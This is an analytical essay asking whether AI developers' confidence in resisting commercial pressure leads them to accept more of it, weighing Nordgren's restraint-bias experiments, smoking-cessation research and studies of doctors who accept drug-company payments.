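# Restraint bias among AI developers: does confidence in resisting commercial pressure lead companies to take on more of it?

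## What restraint bias is and what it would mean for a company to have it

Restraint bias is the tendency to overestimate one's ability to control impulses, which leads people to expose themselves to more temptation than they can resist. The psychologist Loran Nordgren introduced the idea in his Amsterdam dissertation, *Thinking about Feeling* (2007), and developed it with van Harreveld and van der Pligt in *The restraint bias* (2009).

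Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published limits on how they will develop and release them. In the same period they have taken investors' money, signed contracts for computing power, sold products and competed with one another, all of which makes those limits harder to keep. Did confidence that they could resist this commercial pressure lead them to accept more of it? No study appears to have tested restraint bias in AI companies, so an answer has to combine experiments on individuals with the record of what companies did, and applying findings about individuals to companies is an inference.

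### Cold states and hot states

Kellogg Insight's *Don't Overestimate Your Self-Control* (2022) gives the example of an office worker who passes a bowl of leftover Halloween candy on her way back from lunch. She is full, so the candy does not tempt her and she sees no reason to put it out of sight. Three hours later she is hungry and tired, and the bowl is still there. Her mistake was leaving the candy out because she judged her later craving by how she felt after lunch.

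Psychologists say a person is in a hot state when feeling an urge, such as hunger, and in a cold state when not. People in a cold state underestimate how strongly a hot one will drive them. This error is called the cold-to-hot empathy gap, after a term George Loewenstein coined in 1996. Loewenstein attributed it to the limits of memory. People can remember that they were hungry, why, and how hungry they were, but they cannot bring back the feeling, and without it they do not fully believe how strong it is. Nordgren found that participants in a cold state still underestimated the urge when told to judge as if they were in the hot one, which suggests that they were not just forgetting to consider it.

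The error can be large. In a survey that Nordgren cites, 15% of high-school students who smoked less than a cigarette a day expected to be smoking five years later, but 43% were. Among pack-a-day smokers, 30% expected to be smoking and more than 70% were. The survey does not isolate the empathy gap, since teenagers may simply not know how addictive nicotine is. Experience seems to help less than one would expect. Women who had already given birth misjudged their tolerance for the pain of labour as often as first-time mothers did.

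Restraint bias adds a consequence for behavior to the empathy gap. Someone who expects to be tempted can avoid the temptation, dull the urge beforehand, or attach a penalty to giving in. Odysseus doubted that he could resist the sirens, so he had himself tied to the mast. This is self-binding, an arrangement made now that makes it hard to do otherwise later. Nordgren argues that a more confident Odysseus would have taken fewer precautions. The 2009 paper traced this pattern from confidence to relapse in people who had recently quit smoking.

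Nordgren suggested that the finding reaches beyond personal habits. In Kellogg School of Management's *The power of temptation* (2009), the announcement of the paper, he asked how far society needs "oversight or regulatory guidelines for business and political leaders", though he had not studied leaders. The announcement also lists greed among the impulses at issue, although the experiments concerned hunger, addiction and mental fatigue. When he finished his dissertation, Nordgren knew of only one published study that had found an empathy gap outside bodily drives. In that study, students agreed to perform an embarrassing mime in front of their class a week later, but far fewer went through with it when the day came. Commercial pressure may not resemble either hunger or stage fright, but it is arguably closer to stage fright.

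### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. California's Senate Bill 53, which regulates such companies, applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Most of the law's duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year.

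A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and proposed such policies in 2023, counted twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version then in force, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests its models for this capability. If a model has it, the company must strengthen protections against theft and add safeguards against misuse, and if it cannot do so in time, it must hold the model back. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting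 development in eight. Commercial pressure bears most directly on these conditions, because following them means giving up revenue or losing ground to a rival.

Many of the clauses are loosely worded. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. They note that low scores may be natural in so young a field. But they also found that most companies write "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as a pause in development. Such wording is hard for a company to violate and gives outsiders little basis for predicting what it will do.

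### Three claims that can each be false

To say that a company overestimates its restraint is to say that the founders, executives and directors who make its decisions do. The hypothesis about AI companies consists of three claims.

- Those who run frontier developers overestimate their ability to keep their limits under commercial pressure.
- The overestimate causes them to take on more of that pressure.
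- The added pressure causes lapses, meaning that the company breaks, weakens or reinterprets a stated limit when keeping it becomes costly.

A company can lapse without having overestimated its restraint. If a chief executive privately gave a promise even odds of being kept and the company broke it, she may have judged the odds correctly. Overconfidence may also have no effect on how much pressure a company accepts. An overconfident founder may take an investor's money for reasons that would have led a more realistic founder to accept the same terms. Even where overconfidence did lead a company to accept more pressure, that pressure may not explain the lapse, because the company might have dropped the limit anyway, for instance after finding that its tests did not measure what they were supposed to.

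Nordgren's team asked recovering smokers (55 of them, according to the British Psychological Society) about their confidence at the outset and counted relapses four months later. No comparable questionnaire exists for AI companies, and only about a dozen of them have a framework to ask about.

### Why exposure alone proves little

A small calculation shows what the record of a company's deals can and cannot reveal. It is this text's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. A decision-maker chooses a level of exposure e between 0 and 1, where exposure means any choice that increases later pressure, such as taking investors' money. Exposure brings a benefit of b per unit. The true chance of a lapse is e², so that it climbs slowly at first and then steeply, and a lapse costs L. The decision-maker perceives only a share k of the risk. She therefore maximises

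b·e − k·e²·L

and the best choice, by her own lights, is e = b/(2kL).

| Decision-maker | b | k | L | Exposure chosen | Lapse risk she expects | True lapse risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the whole risk | 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.25 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Sees half the risk | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Sees the whole risk, needs the money more | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| Sees the whole risk, minds a lapse less | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% |

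A biased decision-maker who sees only half the risk takes on twice the exposure and is four times as likely to lapse. They expect a net gain of 2.5, but on the true odds the expected gain is zero. Someone who sees the risk accurately but has twice as much to gain from exposure would take on the same amount and have the same one-in-four chance of a lapse. So would someone who sees the risk accurately but cares half as much about a lapse. An outsider who can observe only the deals and the broken promises cannot tell these three apart.

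The three decision-makers differ in what they expected. The biased one thought the risk was one in eight, while the other two knew it was one in four. Showing that an AI company has restraint bias therefore requires evidence of what its leaders believed before the pressure came.

### What would count as evidence of belief

Publishing a commitment is weak evidence that anyone at a company believes in it, because companies have other reasons to publish. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers respond to public assessment when their reputation affects whom they can hire or how regulators treat them. Governments have also asked for pledges. Seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, questioned at the time how much force these would have without legislation. California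 law now requires large frontier developers to post a framework, as the National Law Review notes, so posting one is little evidence of a developer's confidence.

Private documents are better, because their writers had less reason to perform. The fullest example so far comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he alleged that its founders had betrayed its charitable mission. The court file contains notes that Greg Brockman, a co-founder, kept in 2017, when the founders were arguing over whether a non-profit could ever raise enough money. In November of that year he wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (By a b-corp he meant a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.)

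People read these notes in opposite ways. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, reports that Brockman wrote them after he and Sam Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI published longer extracts and replied that the founders never accepted Musk's demand for a commitment, because they thought it would be deceptive to accept and then change course. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). On either reading, Brockman doubted that a promise to remain a non-profit would last, which counts against overconfidence, at least for one founder and one limit. Another of his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", bears on what he hoped to gain, which is b in the illustration, but not on k.

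Founders' statements deserve more weight when they are made before the pressure begins, name a specific condition and go to people who can object. Later explanations are less useful, even when they are honest. In his dissertation, Nordgren found that people in a cold state, when they aren't feeling an urge, also misread their past, underestimating the urge and blaming their failures on something else. An executive who explains two years later why the company had to drop a limit may be making the same mistake.

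A company's legal structure is another kind of evidence, because founders give something up when they bind themselves. They have more reason to do so if they doubt their future restraint. According to 2017 notes of a call among OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever was uneasy about an ordinary corporation because it was "in some sense" not beholden, and he preferred a new entity that would answer to the mission. He seems to have expected strong commercial pressure. But founders may also choose a structure to reassure recruits or officials, and how well it binds them depends largely on who can undo it. Nordgren tells a story about the poet Coleridge, who hired porters to keep him out of opium dens and then, when the craving came, hired other men to scare them off. The twelve safety frameworks that METR examined also all include provisions for their own revision.

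### Four rival explanations

There is little doubt that companies have loosened their limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2026 that the largest of them had weakened key commitments. The reasons are disputed. Four explanations do not require restraint bias, though any of them could operate alongside it. In the illustration, a decision-maker who needs the money twice as much and sees only half the risk chooses an exposure of 1, at which a lapse is certain.

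Frontier AI may simply need outside capital. OpenAI's founders concluded in 2017 that they would eventually have to raise $10 billion, far more than they expected to get from donors. If this is the whole explanation, private records should show that leaders expected the money to make their limits harder to keep, and took it because they saw no other way to do the work.

Competition may prevent any company from holding back while its rivals press ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made this point in a joint call for a slowdown, citing "intense competitive pressure". UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises a formal economic model with a similar result, in which a firm that fears catastrophe may race anyway because staying out would not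 spare it. If competition is the cause, we would expect companies to relax their limits when rivals pull ahead, however confident they are that they can resist pressure. But competition is also a convenient excuse, so a company's claim that rivals forced it to act is weak evidence that they did.

Companies may make some pledges for the sake of their reputation. A company that never expected to keep a limit if doing so required much sacrifice did not overestimate its restraint, and corresponds to the decision-maker in the table who minds a lapse less. Such a company would probably word its policy loosely, give few people inside the authority to enforce it, and show no surprise when it changes. Stelling and colleagues found a good deal of loose wording and few people with enforcement authority. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. But a careful company might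 also choose loose wording when it does not yet know what the tests will show.

Companies may also change a pledge because they learn that it was badly designed. Their leaders wrote the early frameworks before anyone had seen the capabilities in question, so some revision was bound to follow. If learning is the cause, a company should be able to say what it learned, and at least some of its changes should make the limits stricter or more burdensome for itself. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening when a company publishes no log of its changes and the reasons for them. Revisions can be frequent. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later.

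## The four experiments of 2009 and how far they can be trusted

The psychological evidence for restraint bias comes mainly from four studies that Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt published in *The restraint bias*. Like the hypothesis about AI companies, their argument has three parts: people overestimate their self-control, expose themselves to more temptation as a result, and then give in to it. The studies support some of these parts better than others.

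| Study | Participants | Why their confidence differed | Exposure | What counted as giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 72 students | A tiring or an easy task, assigned at random | Share of studying planned for the last week | Nothing: the study recorded only plans |
| Snacks | 79 people at a cafeteria | They happened to be hungry or full | How tempting a snack they chose | Not bringing the snack back a week later |
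| Film | 53 smokers | False test results, assigned at random | How near they kept a cigarette | Smoking during the film |
| Ex-smokers | 55 people who had quit | They already differed | Time with smokers, cigarettes within reach | Relapse four months later |

The researchers set out to change confidence itself only in the film study. In the fatigue study, they changed how tired people were, which in turn changed their confidence. The snack study and the follow-up of ex-smokers compared people who already differed, so something other than confidence could explain the results.

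### Tired students

Nordgren's dissertation contains an earlier and fuller account of the fatigue and snack studies. In the fatigue study, 72 Amsterdam students memorised nine-digit numbers. (Live Science's *Temptation Harder to Resist Than You Think, Study Suggests* reports 74.) Some did five rounds, and others did thirty, which left them tired. The thirty rounds took about twenty minutes, according to National Geographic's *People who think they are more restrained are more likely to succumb*. The students then rated their control over mental fatigue and said how much of the next semester's studying they would leave until the final week.

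On a seven-point scale, the tired students rated their control at 5.09 and the rested students at 5.60. The tired students planned to leave 53% of their studying to the last week, and the rested students 59%. If tiredness had no effect on planning, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The dissertation's figures for how widely the students' plans varied do not fit its own significance test. They are probably ten times too small, which a misplaced decimal point would explain.

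Nobody checked how the students studied, and the result doesn't show that the rested students were wrong about themselves. As Nordgren himself noted, a gap between people in hot and cold states could also mean that those in the hot state are too pessimistic.

Some evidence suggests that a related kind of confidence helps students. *Implicit Theories About Willpower Predict Self-Regulation and Grades in Everyday Life*, by Job, Walton and colleagues, found that among students taking many courses, those who did not think of willpower as a limited resource procrastinated less and earned higher grades than those who did. Believing that willpower does not run out is different from believing that one has a lot of it, so this finding may be compatible with that of the fatigue study. But Job and colleagues measured grades, while the fatigue study measured only intentions.

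The dissertation also includes a study that was not among the four published in 2009 and that comes closest to testing self-binding. Fifty-four men watched either an erotic film or a fashion show. They then read about a fictitious fertility study that would pay them 500 euros to abstain from sex for three weeks. To take part, each had to name a sum of up to 30 euros that he would pay if he failed. The aroused men offered 7.63 euros on average and the others 5.37. Men who were more confident of their control offered less. But failure would already have cost them the 500 euros, so a couple of euros more could hardly have strengthened their resolve. The sums they offered are probably better evidence of how much help they thought they needed. The results favoured the hypothesis, so the authors did not leave the study out to hide a failure.

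### Hungry diners

In the snack study, the researchers stopped people outside a cafeteria, either on their way in, when they were hungry, or on their way out, when they were full. Each person ranked seven snacks and took one. Anyone who brought it back uneaten a week later would receive four euros and keep the snack. Of the 91 participants, twelve did not intend to come back, mostly because they would be elsewhere, and the researchers dropped them. The other 79 all said they meant to return the snack.

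Full people tended to take their first or second favourite snack, and hungry people their second or third. A week later, 39 of the 79 came back with the snack, including 60% of those who had been hungry and 39% of those who had been full. The hungry people had rated their control over hunger at 4.32, lower than the full people's 4.91.

Of the four studies, this one offers the most direct evidence that people overestimate their restraint, because it compares what they intended with what they did. Just over half did not do what they had said they would. The snacks cost about 35 cents each, so people who picked a favourite over a less tempting one risked four euros for very little gain. That choice seems to make little financial sense unless they were sure they could resist.

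The study has several weaknesses. The researchers grouped everyone who failed to return with those who ate the snack, though some may have forgotten or had no time that day. The gap between 60% and 39% comes to about eight people, and its p-value was .06. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about six times in a hundred, and researchers conventionally require fewer than five. The Kellogg School of Management nevertheless told the press that full participants were "significantly less likely" to return their snacks.

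Another problem is that the researchers asked about self-control after people had chosen. Someone who has just picked a chocolate bar and promised not to eat it for a week has a reason to say she controls her hunger well. Her choice may have produced her confidence, rather than the reverse. When Nordgren tested whether confidence explained the link between hunger and choice, the result was again just short of significance.

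### Smokers at a film

The film study is the only one of the four that gave people unfounded confidence. Fifty-three student smokers took a sham test of impulse control and were told at random that they had a high or a low capacity for it. They then had to watch *Coffee and Cigarettes*, a film whose characters smoke throughout, without smoking themselves. They chose whether to keep a cigarette in another room, on the desk, in their hand or, unlit, in their mouth. A harder challenge carried a larger cash reward (Jarrett, 2009, *Step away from the cookie jar!*).

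Smokers told they had little control typically left the cigarette on the desk, while those told they had a lot typically held it. The difference was statistically significant, according to Scientific American. About 33% of the confident group smoked during the film, compared with just over 11% of the others.

These percentages come from only 53 smokers, split into two groups of about equal size. The counts that fit them best are 9 of 27 in the confident group and 3 of 26 in the other. That is a difference of about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to +42, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. An exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about .10. If three of the nine confident smokers had held out, their group's rate would have been about twice the other group's, instead of the three times that the press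 reported. A new study would need about 56 smokers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one reported, and far more if the true difference is smaller.

Of the laboratory situations, the smoking experiment most resembles that of an AI company, because smokers were offered more money for accepting more temptation, as a founder is when an investor offers funding. The reward also makes the result harder to interpret, since a smoker who judged her chances perfectly might still have chosen to hold the cigarette for the larger prize. On the reconstructed counts, 67% of the confident group and 88% of the others got through the film without smoking. The confident group would still have earned more on average if its typical prize was more than about a third larger than the others', so its higher failure rate does not prove that its members chose badly.

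Random assignment solves part of this problem. Because chance decided who received which result, the two groups should have been about equally keen on the money and about equally addicted. In terms of the earlier illustration, b and L should have been the same on average, and only k, the share of the risk that a person perceives, should have differed. The difference in exposure therefore most likely came from the false feedback. AI companies can't be compared this way, because nobody can randomly assign confidence to founders and offer them all the same investment.

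The feedback could have changed more than the smokers' judgment of the risk. A smoker just told by a researcher that she has excellent self-control may hold the cigarette to live up to that description. The experiment also cannot show that smokers overrate their self-control without such feedback, because the researchers supplied the confidence. And since the smokers chose their own level of temptation, it is unclear whether the confident ones gave in because the cigarette was nearer or because they tried less hard to resist. To find out, the researchers would have had to assign the cigarette's position at random too.

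### Ex-smokers

The 55 ex-smokers in the last study came from a smoking-cessation programme and had not smoked for at least three weeks. National Geographic reports that those who felt most in control were less likely to ask others not to smoke around them, and more likely to spend time with smokers, keep cigarettes nearby and think they could have an occasional one without relapsing. Four months later, they were more likely to have relapsed.

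Of the four studies, this one has the most serious lapses in self-control and the longest follow-up, and it took place in people's ordinary lives. It is purely correlational, yet the abstract of *The restraint bias* says that exposure "led to higher rates of relapse", which is a causal claim. An ex-smoker who is only half committed to quitting may see little reason to avoid her smoking friends, and may relapse whether or not she sees them. The belief that an occasional cigarette does no harm is also arguably an early step in relapse, not just a form of exposure to temptation. The abstract calls the confident participants' beliefs "inflated", but a high rating is inflated only if the person's actual control is lower, which a questionnaire about beliefs cannot establish.

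### Confidence also predicts success

Research on quitting smoking generally finds that smokers who are confident they can quit do better. Psychologists call a person's belief that she can carry out a particular task self-efficacy. In 2009, the year of the restraint bias paper, Gwaltney and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 54 studies that had measured smokers' self-efficacy and then followed them. *Self-efficacy in predicting smoking cessation*, a study at an Italian clinic, summarises the meta-analysis as showing that confidence consistently predicted success, though less strongly than expected. More recently, *Individualized Treatment Effects of a Digital Smoking Cessation Intervention* found that smokers who started out more confident benefited more from a digital programme.

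Given that body of work, one follow-up of 55 people is weak evidence that confident quitters generally do worse. They probably do better. This does not refute restraint bias, because people can be better than average at resisting temptation and still overestimate their ability to do so. At the Italian clinic, just over 40% of the highly confident smokers had quit a year later, compared with more than 20% of those with little confidence. The confident smokers were about twice as likely to quit, but most of them still failed. Similarly, the AI company most sure of its restraint could be more restrained than its rivals but less restrained than it expected.

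Outside the laboratory, confidence can come from real ability. A light smoker may feel sure she can quit because quitting is easier for her, and in a survey her success would look like evidence that confidence helps. The false test in the film study raised confidence without changing anyone's ability. It is quite possible that confidence goes with success when it is well founded and does harm when it is not.

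The effect of confidence may depend on what people are confident about. In *Self-perceived ability to cope with stress and depressive mood without smoking*, a study of callers to a telephone quitline, callers who thought they could handle stress and low mood without a cigarette were more likely to be smoke-free a year later. Their forecasts of whether they would be smoke-free in a year did not predict the outcome once the researchers had adjusted for other factors. The best predictor was whether they had smoked in the week before the study began. If companies are at all similar, a chief executive's general assurance that safety will come first should count for less than what the company did the last time a limit was expensive to keep.

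One result does fit Nordgren's account. In *Mechanism of community quitters’ psychological traits on their smoking cessation effects*, people who were confident they could resist smoking in situations involving habit or addiction were less likely to quit. The researchers had not expected this and left explaining it to later work. Most other studies found the opposite, so this result deserves little weight.

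Nordgren argued that confidence is most useful when it is realistic, and that someone who believes she has no control may not try at all. Even when his participants were tired, hungry or aroused, their average confidence ratings stayed above the midpoint of the scale. It is less clear how to keep confidence realistic. Nordgren noted that Alcoholics Anonymous returns to the idea of powerlessness at meeting after meeting, which might mean that people become overconfident again as their cravings fade. In the published paper, as Jarrett quotes it, Nordgren and his co-authors called it "an urgent task for future research" to find out whether lasting changes in these beliefs are possible.

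### People with good self-control keep away from temptation

Another line of research concerns trait self-control, a lasting disposition to act in line with one's goals. Ent, Baumeister and Tice (2015), in *Trait self-control and the avoidance of temptation*, found that people with a lot of it tend to avoid temptation rather than simply resisting it when it comes. Given the chance, they were more likely than others to keep away from distractions.

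Records of daily life show a similar pattern. *Beyond resistance* (2026) combined four datasets in which 559 people reported on their desires 32,049 times during their daily lives. People high in self-control had fewer desires that conflicted with their goals, and they were selective about which desires they indulged. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht's *What's So Great About Self Control* cites a finding by Hofmann and colleagues that about 35% of everyday desires conflicted at least somewhat with an important goal. People rarely tried to resist desires that didn't conflict. Someone who arranges her life so that fewer conflicts arise therefore needs less willpower.

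Recent theory suggests that self-control may also work best when used early. *Unraveling the Relationship Between Trait Self-Control and Subjective Well-Being* gives the example of someone trying to quit smoking who goes to a pub with friends and sees other customers smoke. Her first chance to avoid a cigarette came before she went in, when she had no craving to overcome.

All this supports Nordgren's practical advice to stay away from temptation, but it seems to conflict with what Nordgren's studies found. Researchers usually measure trait self-control by asking people about themselves, and people who report good self-control tend to avoid temptation. Yet in Nordgren's studies, people who reported good control over their impulses sought it out.

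The wording of the questions may explain the difference. In the snack study, participants said whether their hunger was easy to control. Questionnaires on trait self-control also ask about habits and conduct. A woman who never keeps biscuits at home can truthfully report good self-control without believing that she could resist an open packet. Her confidence rests on her precautions, whereas the confident participants in the snack study trusted their willpower. Similarly, an AI company may be confident of keeping its limits because it has turned down money that came with conditions, or because it trusts its leaders to ignore the conditions. Restraint bias would be a worry only in the second case, so the company's precautions matter more than its statement of confidence.

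### What survives

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of any of the four studies in the seventeen years since they came out. Live Science described them at the time as small experiments, done mainly with students, whose results might not hold for other people. The record of similar research is also a reason for caution. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) tested the once widely accepted idea that exerting self-control leaves less of it for the next task. Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, it found an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

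The best-supported finding is that people feel more able to control an urge when they are not feeling it. This was true of fatigue, hunger and sexual arousal, with differences of about half a point on a seven-point scale that are unlikely to be due to chance. Nordgren found the same pattern in smokers with and without cigarette cravings, and in dieters who were hungry or full. However, the half-point differences are modest, and all of these studies came from one research group.

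The claim that unfounded confidence leads people to accept more temptation is plausible but less well supported. Only the film study tests it directly, and the smokers in that study had a financial reason to take the risk. The snack study's results also support the claim, and its participants had little financial reason to choose as they did, but they reported their confidence only after choosing.

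The weakest evidence concerns the step from temptation to giving in. It consists of about a dozen smokers who smoked during a film, a difference of about eight people in how many brought back a snack, and a correlation among 55 ex-smokers. These results are more persuasive together than alone because they agree. There is also little reason to doubt that a cigarette in the hand is harder to resist than one in another room. But the studies don't reliably estimate how much more often overconfident people lapse, so they provide no rate to apply to companies. They do suggest checking companies' records for whether confident leaders accepted terms that more doubtful leaders, with as much to gain, turned down.

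## Doctors who accept drug-company gifts and believe themselves unaffected

Doctors who deal with drug companies resemble an executive deciding whether to release an AI model more closely than smokers or hungry diners do. They are trained professionals with a duty to their patients, and the pressure on them is commercial rather than a bodily craving. Sales representatives visit them to describe a drug, usually bring a meal, and may leave pens or free samples. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *Researchers Review Physician Prescribing Practices Across a Wide Range of Specialties* reports that 67% of US doctors received payments from industry between 2015 and 2017, most often as food and drink.

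### How doctors rate themselves and their colleagues

In 1993–94 researchers surveyed psychiatry trainees at seven Toronto teaching hospitals about their dealings with drug companies and analysed 73 replies. Over a year the median trainee had gone to ten lunches that drug companies paid for and had received gifts worth about $20. The highest figures reported were 70 lunches and $800 in gifts. Of the trainees, 56% said that gifts would not affect their prescribing, and 34% said the same of conversations with sales representatives. Trainees who had received more money and promotional items were more likely to believe that these conversations did not affect them.

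Fewer than a third of the trainees thought the representatives were a source of accurate information, and fewer than half would have kept up the same amount of contact with them without the gifts. So the gifts influenced how much time many of the trainees spent with representatives, whether or not the gifts affected what they prescribed.

*Of principles and pens* (2001) reports a confidential questionnaire completed by 105 of the 117 first- and second-year residents in one internal medicine programme. Of these, 61% said industry promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed other doctors were similarly unaffected.

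The two figures do not strictly contradict each other. If 61% of doctors really are immune and 39% are not, a resident can truthfully say both that she is unaffected and that doctors in general are affected. Testing whether the residents were wrong about themselves requires data on what doctors prescribe.

### Prescriptions after a free meal

*Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest review of that evidence. It covers 36 studies containing 101 separate analyses. In 89 of the analyses, doctors who received payments prescribed more of the paying company's drug, more branded drugs or more expensive ones. No study found only null results. Twenty-five studies looked for a dose-response relationship, in which larger or more frequent payments go with more prescribing, and found evidence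 of one.

But the reviewers judged 21 of the 36 studies to be at serious risk of bias. The main problem is that sales representatives seek out doctors who already prescribe a lot, so paid doctors would prescribe more even if the payments had no effect. A newer review of painkiller prescribing, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026), has a similar weakness because all ten of its studies were observational. Of its 44 comparisons, 38 linked payments to higher prescribing or spending. The other six concerned restrictions on marketing and fit the same pattern, pointing towards less prescribing where restrictions applied.

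One way around the problem is to compare the same doctor before and after a payment. *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) followed more than 20,000 US doctors who gave cancer drugs to patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Spending on a drug rose 4% in the year after a doctor received a payment connected with it. The rise began in the month of the payment and faded within the year. Meals accounted for 97% of the payments, and 90% of all payments were below $35.

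A representative who buys lunch also talks about the drug, so the doctor may simply have learned something useful. If so, patients should live longer, but Carey and colleagues found no sign that they did. Their estimates rule out a fall in one-year mortality of more than about 0.74 percentage points. The paid doctors had also begun to treat patients who were less likely to die, which by itself should have lowered mortality.

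An earlier paper, *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2021), examined drugs covered by Medicare's prescription plan. It also found that prescribing rose just after a payment, with no sign of a rise beforehand. But the quality of the drugs prescribed hardly changed, and when five major drugs went off patent, doctors who had received payments from the makers switched their patients to cheap generic versions as fast as other doctors did. The influence therefore seems real but modest, and it did not always lead to worse choices.

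None of these studies asked doctors whether they felt immune and then examined the same doctors' prescriptions. An average rise of 4% could reflect a rise of about 10% among the 39% who admit to some influence and no rise among the rest. (These figures come from two different groups of doctors, so this is only an illustration.) It is unlikely that the doctors who feel immune are exactly the ones who are immune, but the prescribing data cannot rule it out.

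Doctors seem to differ in how they respond to payments. Huang, Li and Basu, in *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship*, had 267 doctors divide money between themselves and a stranger over 25 rounds, and classed as altruistic the 18% who clearly gave the stranger's gain more weight than their own. The other doctors received roughly twice as much from industry, a difference of $1,775 a year, and unlike the altruists, they prescribed more of a drug after a payment for it. There were only about 48 altruists, and drug companies may have targeted the two groups differently. Still, the result offers an explanation for exposure other than confidence. Doctors who accept more from industry may care less about how this affects others, like the decision-maker in the earlier illustration who minds a lapse less.

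### A bias that feels like judgment

In *A Social Science Perspective on Gifts to Physicians From Industry* (2003), Jason Dana and George Loewenstein proposed that gifts influence doctors through self-serving bias. Loewenstein's work on the empathy gap also underlies restraint bias. People who stand to gain from a conclusion favour the evidence for it without intending to or noticing that they do. A doctor who has enjoyed a company's hospitality reads the trial results for its drug a little more generously, finds them persuasive, and prescribes it, sincerely believing that she chose it on its merits.

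*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, had demonstrated the effect in a setting without doctors. Pairs of participants received the papers from a lawsuit over a road accident and tried to agree on a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. They also predicted what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. When participants learned their roles before reading the papers, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Partners' predictions of the award were also much closer together in the second group. Both groups had the same papers and incentives, so the difference came from knowing their side while reading.

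A doctor with a self-serving bias overestimates her objectivity rather than her willpower. An ex-smoker who wants a cigarette knows that she wants it, and if she lights one she knows that she has lapsed. The doctor is aware of no craving or lapse, so she does not think the situation calls for willpower. Overestimating either may have the same practical result, because a person who sees little danger in exposure has little reason to avoid it.

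Doctors also have a harder time discovering that they were overconfident. A smoker who relapses finds out, but a doctor may prescribe a drug for years without learning that a lunch influenced the choice. Mooney, Austad and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on Pharmaceutical Promotion*, surveyed 291 people as medical students or residents in 2011 and again in 2024. The share who thought that contact with sales representatives creates unconscious bias did not change, while the share who thought that marketing can provide useful information rose from 66% to 77%. But more of them also strongly agreed that marketing threatens trust in medicine (15%, up from 6%). Only a third of those contacted replied, so the others may have changed more.

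### The illusion of invulnerability

In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues tested whether people can stop believing that persuasion works only on others. They taught students to distinguish advertisements that relied on genuine experts from those that relied on false authorities, such as a model posing as a stockbroker. After the training, students found the deceptive advertisements less persuasive and the honest ones more so. In a second experiment, the effect carried over to new advertisements and lasted beyond the laboratory session.

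The third experiment bears most directly on confidence. Some students received the training with a general warning that they too could be fooled. Others first judged an advertisement, and the researchers then told them to look back at their answers and that if they had found it even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. These students became the most resistant to deceptive advertisements, while the general warning had much less effect. One's own answer is harder to dismiss than a general warning, which is easy to accept and then apply to other people.

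The result also suggests that confidence can do harm without increasing exposure. The researchers chose the advertisements for all the students, so the less resistant students had not sought out more temptation. They presumably scrutinised the advertisements less because they saw no need to. That makes it more plausible that the confident smokers in the film study smoked partly because they tried less hard to resist. But the students were judging advertisements with nothing of their own at stake, which is very different from deciding whether to keep a costly promise.

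### Which came first

Restraint bias could explain the Toronto correlation: trainees who thought that sales talk could not sway them saw no reason to stay away, and so collected more gifts. We would equally expect the correlation if the gifts came first, because someone who has eaten dozens of free lunches has a reason to conclude that they did no harm. Inexperience could also explain both the confidence and the gifts, since junior trainees went to two to three times as many lunches as senior ones and thought more highly of the representatives as teachers. Some trainees may also have been right that the conversations did not affect them, and so had less reason to refuse.

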